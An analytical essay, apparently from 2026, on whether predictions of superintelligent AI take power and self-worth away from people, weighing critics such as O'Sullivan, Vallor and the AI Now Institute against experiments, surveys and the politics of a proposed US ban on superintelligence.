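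Kulveit and his co-authors call this a substantial risk and say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. AI has not yet had large effects on employment, so most people still have the leverage that comes from being needed.

One step in the argument doesn't require capable AI. When people expect AI to take over a task, companies and individuals have less reason to invest in learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". For example, a publisher might stop training translators in 2026 because it expects AI to replace them by 2030. If AI turned out to be mediocre at translating novels, the publisher might have to use it anyway, because the people who would have become experienced translators by 2035 were never trained.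 The mistaken belief would then have taken work and influence away from people, but it would be a belief about AI that can translate novels, which is far short of superintelligence.

### "You can't stop us"

O’Sullivan makes the fullest case that predicting superintelligence itself takes power away from people. When technology executives say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". Building a superintelligence would take many decisions about money, research and electricity, and people could make each of them differently. People who take its arrival for granted stop asking whether anyone should build it. Investors, researchers and governments then act on the prediction, which makes it more likely to come true.

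The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, describes a "veneer of inevitability" around AGI, the idea that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will. It argues that this idea gives governments an excuse to do nothing, even though today's AI already affects their citizens.

O'Sullivan adds that forecasters have kept pushing back their predictions of human-level AI since the mid-twentieth century, and now tend to expect it in five to 20 years. He thinks this timeframe helps companies because it is near enough to justify investment and far enough away to delay accountability. But sincere forecasters who were wrong would also have kept pushing back their dates. Some leading forecasts are also now too near-term to delay accountability for long. The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027.

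Someone can believe both that superintelligence is coming soon and that governments could prevent it. Bernie Sanders takes the prospect seriously and wants to make building it a crime. The claim that nobody can prevent it rests mostly on competition. Each company or country thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. Even if each is right, none would hand over the lead if they all agreed to stop and could check on one another. The difficulty of stopping alone is therefore a reason to negotiate. Executives who go from "we can't stop alone" to "nobody can stop this" make the mistake O'Sullivan describes.

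### Who counts as an expert

*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) examines how company leaders claim authority over the future. Barkett compares two essays from autumn 2024, Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (about 1,000 words) and Dario Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (about ten times as long), and finds the same four rhetorical moves in both.

In the "self-exemption move", a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it on. Amodei writes that he is often "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. He then predicts that AI could cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan. Barkett thinks the disclaimer makes the prophecy more persuasive because the writer seems too sensible to be a prophet.

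Both essays also present AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an Intelligence Age, as if the last stage did not depend on companies choosing to build AI. Both essays mention risks, but the risks don't change their forecasts. Both also describe a good future that seems to depend on companies like the authors' own, but they leave out competitors, revenue and investors.

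Barkett distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by asking whether the caution limits the claims that follow. Amodei does better on this test than Barkett allows. His essay lists five things that would hold back even a very intelligent machine, including the speed of the physical world and a lack of data. His main forecast is that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, although he says he is open to 1,000 years' worth. The caution therefore limits his main forecast somewhat. When he called for slower development in September 2026, he also treated the pace as something people can choose.

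Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of two essays can't show how readers respond. An essay that invites readers to defer to its author may annoy them instead.

The AI Now Institute describes who would lose if people did defer. Nurses have fought for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have fought against facial recognition in classrooms. If people believe AGI will solve every hard problem, they start to treat AI specialists as experts on medicine, education and climate, and those who know these fields lose standing. As an example, the institute cites researchers who announced that an AI-driven laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials. Two materials chemists then criticised them for overlooking systematic errors. Talk of AGI transforming work similarly treats workers as passive, although they know best how their jobs are done.

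O'Sullivan calls the result "learned helplessness", a sense that ordinary people can't shape technology and must leave it to visionary engineers. He argues that citizens don't need to know how crime-prediction software learns to decide whether the police should use it, just as they don't need to understand engines to debate transport policy.

This answer works well for predictive policing but is less complete for superintelligence. Whether a country needs to restrict self-improving AI depends partly on whether AI is improving itself, and much of the evidence is inside the companies, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. That secrecy would give companies an advantage even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. Outside evaluators with real access would reduce the advantage. Barkett also wants public forums where the companies have to appear as businesses with their own interests and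 people discuss the main decisions about AGI as choices.

### Spending on a promised future

O'Sullivan describes AI financing as an arrangement in which companies win either way. Private investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, but if they don't, the public bears the cost of energy-intensive data centres and of industrial policies designed around them.

For example, a power company might borrow $3 billion to build a power station for a new data centre, expecting the centre to pay for it over 30 years. If the centre closed after six years and its contract didn't make the owner pay the rest, the power company's other customers might have to pay it over the next 24 years because of a forecast that somebody else had made.

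The AI Now Institute argues that AGI must always seem close but not yet achieved for this investment to continue, and that the promise of AGI is also used to excuse present harms. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people are not set up to cooperate on climate change. On this reasoning, it is better to build more data centres because AGI might find a solution.

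The institute also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars of public money. The programme promised broad advances in AI and gained support because people feared Japan would dominate the field, but it failed even by its own standards. AI companies today have many more paying customers, so many of the data centres could be useful even if superintelligence never arrives. The public's potential losses depend on contracts and subsidies, and O'Sullivan does not estimate them.

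Investment can take choices away from people who have never thought about superintelligence, even if only a few investors and officials believe the forecast or act as if they do.

### Attention to present harms

Critics also often complain that talk of superintelligence distracts people from harm AI is already doing. O'Sullivan points to Amazon warehouses, where handheld devices direct workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, and to the low-paid workers who view images of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. Meanwhile, he writes, governments set up teams to study hypothetical disasters. His examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and the British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute.

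Milton Mueller makes a related complaint in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), whose subtitle calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". If Mueller is right that no machine intelligence will be truly general, laws written for one would cover something that will never exist, and lawmakers would do better to regulate particular uses of AI. Salvaggio similarly argues that AGI distracts policymakers from better-defined goals. He notes that 77% of the AI researchers in the AAAI's 2025 survey preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

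The laws are weak evidence that officials were distracted from present harms. Biden's order also dealt with civil rights, competition and labour, and O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms. Officials certainly spent time on future dangers, but they might not have spent that time on warehouse workers otherwise.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make the public care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

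Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

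The table shows how the headlines about survival changed people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of tests they had run.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not reported | +0.12 |
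| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they also distracted people from present harms, the lower three rows should show mostly negative numbers, but only one is negative. That drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051), was less than 5% of the width of the scale, and did not recur in the larger third experiment. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate about AI "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

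The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from present harms. They can't show what years of such headlines would do, or much about the effect on institutions. A reader can worry about both extinction and bias, but a legislative committee with time for ten hearings a year has to choose what to hold them on. Editors have limited space on the front page, and foundations have limited money for grants. To test for distraction in institutions, researchers would have to count hearings, articles and grants over several years and see whether work on present harms fell as work on catastrophic risk grew.

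Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, responded to the study by saying that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also thought that campaigners against catastrophic risk had not crowded out those working on present harms, as had been feared. Since Biden's order, the two groups had often benefited from each other's efforts, though they seldom worked together.

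### Alarm without action

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction from AI left people worried but did not move them to act. About 60% of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, but three years of prominent warnings had not produced sustained public mobilisation. Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

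They also wrote 18 messages and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they might give every message a high score.

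Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, although they ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and his co-authors suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI.

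The result is better evidence about campaigning than about disempowerment. The test only compares messages with each other, so a message that comes last can still make some people more likely to act. It also records which message people choose, not whether they later write to a politician.

Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. The researchers also found that people saw AI as something that "happens to them". This resembles the helplessness O'Sullivan describes, but it came up in discussions of ordinary AI and technological change. Someone who fears losing an office job to a chatbot can feel powerless without believing in superintelligence.

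Hoes and Gilardi came closer to measuring action by asking participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. However, the main text of their article reports only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

Researchers could test this more directly by randomly assigning people to read one of three short articles, saying that superintelligence is inevitable, that it may be coming but laws could stop it, or that it is a myth. They would then invite everyone to send a letter to their representative, and check again a month later. If 10% of those who read that superintelligence is inevitable sent a letter, compared with 20% of those who read that laws could stop it, the result would strongly support O'Sullivan. The third group's responses would show whether calling superintelligence a myth makes people more or less willing to act.

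### The politics of 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 were evidence against the idea that belief in superintelligence makes people passive. On 3 September, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

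*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Sanders and Casar propose prison terms of up to 20 years for people who break the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. They also want the United States to seek international agreements so that nobody builds superintelligence elsewhere.

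The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than Bostrom's. It covers any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that developers could easily modify to do so. Because matching people is enough, anyone who agrees with the *Nature* commentary that AGI already exists could conclude that the bill would outlaw models people use today. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

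*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Belief in superintelligence evidently led people like Scholz to act.

The sponsors' motives are harder to separate. In March, Sanders had drafted a bill to halt data centre construction. The first finding in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) concerns expert warnings of catastrophe. But when Sanders's Senate office announced the bill in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, it also demanded that workers share in the gains from AI and that data centres not raise electricity prices. In *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar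 call for ban on artificial superintelligence*, Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) quote Casar urging Democrats to become "AI populists" and stand with working people against billionaires.

The September bill followed a series of AI-powered cyberattacks, and Common Dreams described it as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Someone could support the bill because of those incidents without expecting machines to surpass people at everything.

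Voters heard mostly about problems nearer than superintelligence. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties in the November midterm elections campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and that groups favouring AI safety did well. The groups' results may be weak evidence about AI, since Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and a group can look successful by backing candidates who were going to win anyway.

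These campaigns match what Trippenbach and his co-authors would have predicted from their message tests. Jobs, children and household bills probably moved far more voters than superintelligence did. But those worries alone would hardly have led anyone to propose a ban on superintelligence rather than, say, rules for electricity prices. *Reason* reported in November that Casar had called after the election for the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement. Anyone who didn't take the prospect of superintelligence seriously would be unlikely to make that a priority.

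Transformer thought strong legislation on AI had become much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. The sponsors, employees and campaigners had not concluded that they were powerless, so events in 2026 show that people can believe in superintelligence and still act politically. It is harder to tell how many people the belief discourages, because someone who gives up on politics doesn't endorse a bill or join a campaign.

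### How the word "myth" could disempower people

People who expect powerful AI argue that calling superintelligence a myth can itself disempower people, because those who hear this have no reason to prepare and may not start until it is too late. The argument is stronger if Kulveit and colleagues are right that ordinary people have power because employers and governments depend on them. Today a strike can close a business, and a government needs its citizens' taxes. If AI took over most work, people would lose much of this leverage just when they needed it most. On this view, they should set the terms for AI while they still have that leverage.

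Timing matters because laws and institutions take years to build. Suppose superintelligence would arrive in 2031, and a country needs two years to pass a law and three more to set up an agency to enforce it. Its citizens would have to start in 2026. If critics persuaded them that superintelligence was a myth and they didn't change their minds until 2029, the agency would open in 2034, three years too late.

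The argument doesn't require certainty that superintelligence is coming. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title comes from the risk-management principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. People buy fire insurance even though their houses will probably never burn down. On this view, a critic who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving within ten years should still want to prepare for it, and would mislead people by calling it a myth.

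Critics can reply that people who don't believe in superintelligence don't have to be passive. O'Sullivan wants developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, workers to help decide how employers use AI, and international agreements to limit the most dangerous research. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. Trippenbach and his co-authors, who do worry about catastrophe, expect that independent audits and safety tests introduced because of harm to children could later help against larger dangers. Voters who dismiss superintelligence could support all these measures.

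Preparation can also take power away from people. A government that feared imminent catastrophe might put AI in the hands of a few trusted companies or security agencies and tell everyone else there was no time for debate. Fire insurance costs a family a small premium, but a pause on advanced AI could delay useful medicines, and a definition as broad as the one in the Sanders bill could expose people to prison for building fairly ordinary systems. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that would do little harm if superintelligence never comes, such as giving outside evaluators access to AI companies.

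Disbelief in superintelligence does the most harm to measures that only make sense if it is possible. People can want safer chatbots or cheaper electricity without believing in it. But a voter who is sure that machines will never design better machines has little reason to support a ban on recursive self-improvement, or a treaty that lets inspectors look for it in other countries. Such a treaty would probably take the longest to negotiate, so a few years of mistaken disbelief would harm it most.

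## Whether calling AI superhuman makes people feel inferior

People can keep their votes, their jobs and their bargaining power and still come to believe that they are worth less than a machine. The German philosopher Günther Anders named this feeling "Promethean shame" in his 1956 book *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man"), long before computers could hold a conversation. He had noticed it in a friend, T., at an exhibition of new machines in California in 1942. T. fell silent and hid his hands behind his back, as if embarrassed by how clumsy they were compared with the machines.

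Anders thought that modern people feel inferior to the things they make, whereas Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity in Greek myth, could be proud of what he had done. Engineers design a machine for its task and can replace any part that wears out, but a person is born with a body that nobody designed and can't exchange it for a newer one. On this account, T. was ashamed of having been born instead of manufactured. One man's reaction is slight evidence about a whole society, but the idea can be tested. If Anders was right, people should think less of themselves after watching a machine outperform them.

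The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that people lower themselves to make machines look clever. His example was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and tries to tell which is which. The judge may fail because the computer is very good, or because the judge has come to expect very little of people. Lanier thought schools had made the same mistake when they trained pupils for standardised tests so that an algorithm would rate them highly.

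Lanier's argument is strongest where people can change the standard they judge AI by. Someone who calls a chatbot a good friend because it always answers may have forgotten what else friends do. The argument is weaker where the standard stays fixed, as it did for the mathematical proofs of 2026, because proof-checking software applies the same rules however impressed people are.

### Superman and the cheetah

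Vallor objects to the word "superhuman", which she argues means human but more so. A cheetah runs faster than any person ever has, but people don't call it superhuman. Superman is superhuman because he also loves, grieves, hopes and doubts more intensely than ordinary people do. His flight and strength wouldn't be enough, since a rocket can fly and a forklift can lift heavy things.

Vallor says that today's AI lacks what matters most in being human, because it can't feel pain, joy or love and has no sense of its place in the world. Calling it superhuman therefore implies that these things were never an important part of being human, and that a person is only someone who completes tasks more slowly than the machine. She thinks that people who absorb this picture will come to judge themselves by their output, as factory owners have long wanted them to.

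At a machine learning conference in September 2023, she asked Yoshua Bengio how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. By her account, Bengio interrupted with "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" and asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations. Later in the session he returned to her question and seemed to want common ground.

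Bengio's reply would be a good answer to someone who thought no machine could ever have a mind. But Vallor accepts that the brain might be a computer, though she doubts it, and she was asking about the systems of 2023. The two views are also more compatible than the exchange suggests. Someone who believes that people are machines can still point out that people can love their children and a chess program can't. Vallor says that AI is "dark inside", which she can't prove because there is no accepted test for consciousness, but Bengio's question doesn't show that she is wrong.

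Another reply is that researchers often use "superhuman" only about a single task. Few people who hear that a program is superhuman at chess conclude that they are inferior to it as people. Vallor's complaint is stronger when the speaker doesn't name the task. "Superhuman AI" sounds like a judgment of the whole system, and Bengio's loose definition doesn't specify which tasks are meant.

The broadest reply is that human worth never depended on being the best at anything. Almost everyone has always been worse than somebody else at everything they do, and courts punish attackers regardless of how clever their victims were. Vallor would agree, since she wants people to measure themselves by something other than performance, but she worries that talk of superhuman AI makes them forget this. Her evidence is mostly anecdotal. She writes that when she tells an audience that ChatGPT merely generates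 expected patterns of words, somebody is likely to answer in all seriousness, "But so are we." That answer may show that a few people hold a bleak theory of the mind, but not that they feel worse about themselves or that the word "superhuman" is to blame.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with stronger machines since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion. Yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022, though many of those accounts are inactive. People still watch grandmasters to see what a person can do under pressure, even when a free program on the same screen points out their mistakes.

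The Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and retired in November 2019, aged 36. He cited AI as a reason, telling the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". This may not have been his only reason, as he had also been in a dispute with the association that runs professional Go in South Korea.

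How much a stronger machine hurts a player may depend on why they play. An amateur ranked 50,000th in the world will hardly notice when a machine makes her 50,001st, but Lee had organised his life around being first. AI can badly hurt anyone who values an activity mainly for their rank in it, and such people are probably more common at the top of a profession than elsewhere.

*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, using a program stronger than any human to score each one. The quality of the moves rose markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before, and the quality of these new moves improved.

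This is consistent with what Lee said, because Shin and colleagues measured how well people played, while Lee was talking about his reasons for playing. Someone can learn a great deal from a machine and still enjoy the game less. But the result counts against the idea that living with a superior machine makes people give up and get worse.

Chess and Go professionals are also unusually safe from being replaced by better programs, because spectators want to watch people compete. A company that needs a contract translated, however, may not care who translates it.

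### The same poem with a different author

Psychologists have tested experimentally for effects on self-confidence, and one of the larger series of experiments produced a result that Anders would not have expected. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2026) showed two groups the same piece of work, telling one that AI had made it and the other that another survey participant had. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, to what extent they thought they could have done better. Including supplementary studies, 6,801 people took part.

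The table gives average confidence in each group. The last column is Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Work | Participants | Told it was by AI | Told it was by a person | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 400 | 3.71 | 3.24 | 0.27 |
| Drawing | 399 | 4.07 | 3.00 | 0.56 |
| Poem | 400 | 3.74 | 2.91 | 0.49 |
| Story | 400 | 5.00 | 3.90 | 0.67 |
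| Cartoon caption | 401 | 3.77 | 3.05 | 0.45 |
| Factual paragraph | About 400 | 3.05 | 3.03 | About 0 |

An effect of 0.27 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one told about AI would be the more confident of the two about 58% of the time. For the story, the figure would be about 68%. The poem was by Robert Frost, one of America's most famous poets, and people were more likely to believe they could outdo him when they thought a computer had written it.

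Reich and Teeny explain the result by social comparison, the habit of judging oneself against others. Participants thought AI was worse than people at creative work, so comparing themselves with it was flattering. They thought AI and people were about equally good at writing a factual paragraph about rain, and the label made no difference on that task. The experiment did not include a task at which people thought AI was clearly better, which is where Promethean shame ought to appear.

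The extra confidence made people more willing to write, but it didn't improve what they wrote. After reading the story, 23.5% of those who thought AI had written it were willing to write one themselves, compared with 14.5% of the others. Participants who had seen an "AI" cartoon caption also rated their own captions as funnier, but three raters who didn't know which group anyone was in found no difference between the groups' captions.

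The main experiments had no group that rated its own ability without seeing somebody else's work. The label "AI" may therefore have raised people's confidence, or the label "human" may have lowered it, since reading a stranger's good poem can be discouraging.

An experiment in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* suggests the opposite about effort. Participants who believed AI had written a set of slogans found their task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations, and were 3.4 percentage points less willing to contribute a slogan of their own. Only 26% contributed one, so the drop was about an eighth of the usual rate. Both results could be right, since people may feel sure they could beat a machine and still see less point in trying.

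In *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), participants wrote their own dating advice and also read some by ChatGPT. Those who read ChatGPT's advice first rated their own as less authentic, at 6.18 out of 7 compared with 6.45 for the others (d = 0.35), but they did not rate it lower in quality or effectiveness. Even the lower authenticity rating was well above the 5.25 that participants on average gave ChatGPT.

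Osborne and Bailey then repeated the experiment but said that another person had written ChatGPT's advice. Participants now rated that advice higher in quality than their own (6.01 versus 5.34). When they knew that it came from ChatGPT, they had rated the two about equally (5.60 and 5.47). Knowing that a machine wrote the advice seems to have protected people from an unfavourable comparison, because they rated the advice lower.

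### What people count as human

Vallor's claim is partly about how people think of humanity as a whole, which other experiments address more directly. In *The AI Effect*, Santoro and Monin (2023) ran five studies with 5,111 people to test whether news of AI changes what people consider essential to being human. Of the 20 attributes they used, people thought AI shared ten to some degree, such as logic, memory and language, and considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a personality, holding beliefs and feeling love.

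*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main test, by Santoro and Monin. About 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential various attributes were to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to distinctively human attributes. They did not give lower ratings to attributes that AI shares, such as logic, though Santoro and Monin had expected them to.

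Reading about powerful machines made people value personality and relationships more, which is close to the opposite of what Vallor fears. The result better fits the hopeful end of her essay, where she borrows an idea from the philosopher Albert Borgmann. He noticed that home cooking gained prestige after the microwave oven made it unnecessary, and that treadmills didn't stop people from running outdoors. Vallor hopes that AI will likewise remind people what they care about. But it's easy to rate love as essential to humanity in a survey, and doing so doesn't show that anybody spent more time with their family or felt better about being bad at logic.

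Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that machines that seem to have feelings can lower people's idea of what humans are like. They argue that people mentally group such machines with humans, and since even an emotional machine seems less than fully human, this lowers their view of the whole group.

In one experiment, 195 people watched a robot called Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind and were then more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Their average support was 3.04 out of 7, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group (d = 0.38). Both averages are below the middle of the scale, so both groups still disliked the ideas on average.

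Another experiment, with 280 people, used an article about AI instead of a robot. One version said AI could understand and respond to emotions, and the other said it couldn't really feel them. Participants rated an average person on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human). Those who had read about emotional AI gave a rating of 78, and the others gave 83. Participants also read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, then chose whether to enter to win an Amazon or a Costco gift card. About 65% of those who had read about emotional AI chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others.

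Kim and McGill told 651 people about a therapy program that responds to emotions, a program that makes complex medical diagnoses, or a simple program that summarises surveys. Only the therapy program made people think of others as less human. The diagnosis program did not have this effect, though it is much closer to what most AI companies mean by "superhuman".

Kim and McGill also tested a robot with abilities no human has. In a study of another 451 participants, they told some that Atlas could see infrared and X-rays. Among people who had watched it dance, those who learned of these extra senses dehumanised others less, scoring 2.83 out of 7, compared with 3.32 for those who hadn't. The researchers think such strange abilities reminded people that a robot belongs in a different category. Among people who had watched the parkour, learning of the extra senses made no significant difference.

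X-ray vision is different from superior intelligence, so these results don't show that superhuman machines in general are good for people's view of humanity. A robot that could see through walls might seem alien, while one that gave wiser advice than any friend might seem like a better sort of person. The results are therefore partly compatible with Vallor's argument. If people take "superhuman" to mean like a person but more so, as Vallor does, the word might encourage the grouping that Kim and McGill found harmful, but it might discourage that grouping if they take it to mean that a machine has strange powers.

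### Working beside something better

Most of these experiments asked people to read about AI or look at its work, but in *Who's Better?* (Yaar and Erel, 2025), participants worked beside a robot. They searched for symbols printed on cubes while the robot did a similar task and seemed to do better, worse, or about as well. The robot never interacted with them, yet participants beside a robot that seemed to outperform them ended up with lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities than the others, and made more mistakes.

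This is the clearest evidence for something like Promethean shame. It agrees with a 2019 experiment at Cornell University, in which Kshirsagar and colleagues had people compete against a robot for cash prizes. When the robot did better, people rated themselves as less competent and tried slightly less hard. Neither experiment shows that the effect lasts beyond the laboratory. It may fade within hours of a single session but persist in people who work beside a robot every day.

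People's reactions also seem to depend on whether the AI waits for instructions or acts on its own. *The New Social Image* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people imagined working with an AI system in four video scenes. They were most confident in their own abilities when the system was competent and waited for instructions, with an average score of 5.79. When it was equally competent but acted on its own, the average fell to 4.21, slightly below the 4.55 for an incompetent system that waited. People may see a capable tool as an extension of themselves until it acts like a colleague, and then see it as a rival. If so, the AI agents of 2026 are more likely to make people feel inferior than the chatbots of 2023, even if they are equally skilled.

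### Feeling worthless and fearing for one's job

Someone who fears losing work to AI doesn't necessarily feel inferior to it. A translator who loses her clients to a cheap program needs an income, but she may remain certain, perhaps correctly, that she writes better than the program does. Another translator may have a secure job and still feel stupid whenever he sees how quickly the program works, in which case he needs a different way of judging himself.

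*Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) describes a series of studies with more than 2,000 people in Europe and North America. People generally preferred that other workers be replaced by humans rather than robots, but the preference reversed when they imagined losing their own job. Being replaced by a person threatened their self-worth more, since it implied that somebody like them was better. They worried more about their economic future when the replacement was a robot, perhaps because a whole occupation might disappear.

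On this evidence, being outperformed by a machine is in one respect less humiliating than being outperformed by a person. Few people feel insulted that a crane can lift more than they can. But this depends on people seeing machines as too different from themselves for the comparison to matter, and they may not continue to see a program that writes and talks that way.

Wang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI*, surveyed 507 journalism and communication students in China, whose future work overlaps heavily with what AI can already do. Students who more often compared their abilities with AI's were more anxious that it would replace them, and anxious students saw less value in their profession. But students who made the comparison more often were also keener to learn how to use AI, and those who were keen saw more value in their profession.

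For each link, Wang and colleagues report how many standard deviations one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation. Multiplying these numbers along each route gives the following rough results.

| Route from comparing oneself with AI to valuing the profession | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Through anxiety about being replaced | 0.416 × −0.593 | −0.25 |
| Through motivation to learn about AI | 0.321 × 0.468 | +0.15 |
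| Direct link | None needed | +0.33 |
| Total | | +0.23 |

Students who more often compared themselves with AI valued their profession slightly more overall, even though comparison was also linked to anxiety. That link was stronger among students who saw AI as an obstacle to their development. Wang and colleagues surveyed each student only once, so they can't tell whether comparison causes either result. Ambitious students may, for example, compare themselves with AI more. The survey also measured how much students valued the profession, which isn't the same as how much they valued themselves.

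Mathematicians faced a harsher comparison with AI in 2026. In October, three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, while 9% said they had become more likely. He also reports that 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated.

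Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) adds that 76.3% of those who answered a question about jobs expected AI to make a tenure-track post harder to get. According to the report, the voluntary survey doesn't represent all mathematicians. People who were upset about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question about staying in mathematics also didn't measure how far the probability had fallen, so a drop from 95% to 90% counted the same as a decision to leave.

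Much of this is a realistic fear for one's job. The Chinese outlet DeepTech, in *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), cites a respondent who asked whether a university would rather pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher or give a professor $2,000 worth of AI use. That question is about budgets, and someone could ask it without feeling inferior to AI. Some respondents were already spending time checking proofs that professors had generated with AI.

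But the mathematicians also described a loss that money wouldn't make up for. More than half said they would rather leave the field than only digest and explain AI's proofs. Respondents most often said they had chosen mathematics to understand a subject deeply or to create and appreciate beauty, with solving problems in third place. AI can give them a correct proof without the experience of working it out. One respondent compared such a proof to a solid bridge between two peaks, which a person could cross without learning why it had to stand there.

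Losing a cherished activity is also different from feeling inferior. Woodruff told *Scientific American* about one young mathematician who said they felt useless, which does sound like low self-worth, and according to DeepTech similar feelings were common among young researchers. But the published figures cover careers, motivation and attitudes to AI, so they can't show how many respondents had come to think less of themselves.

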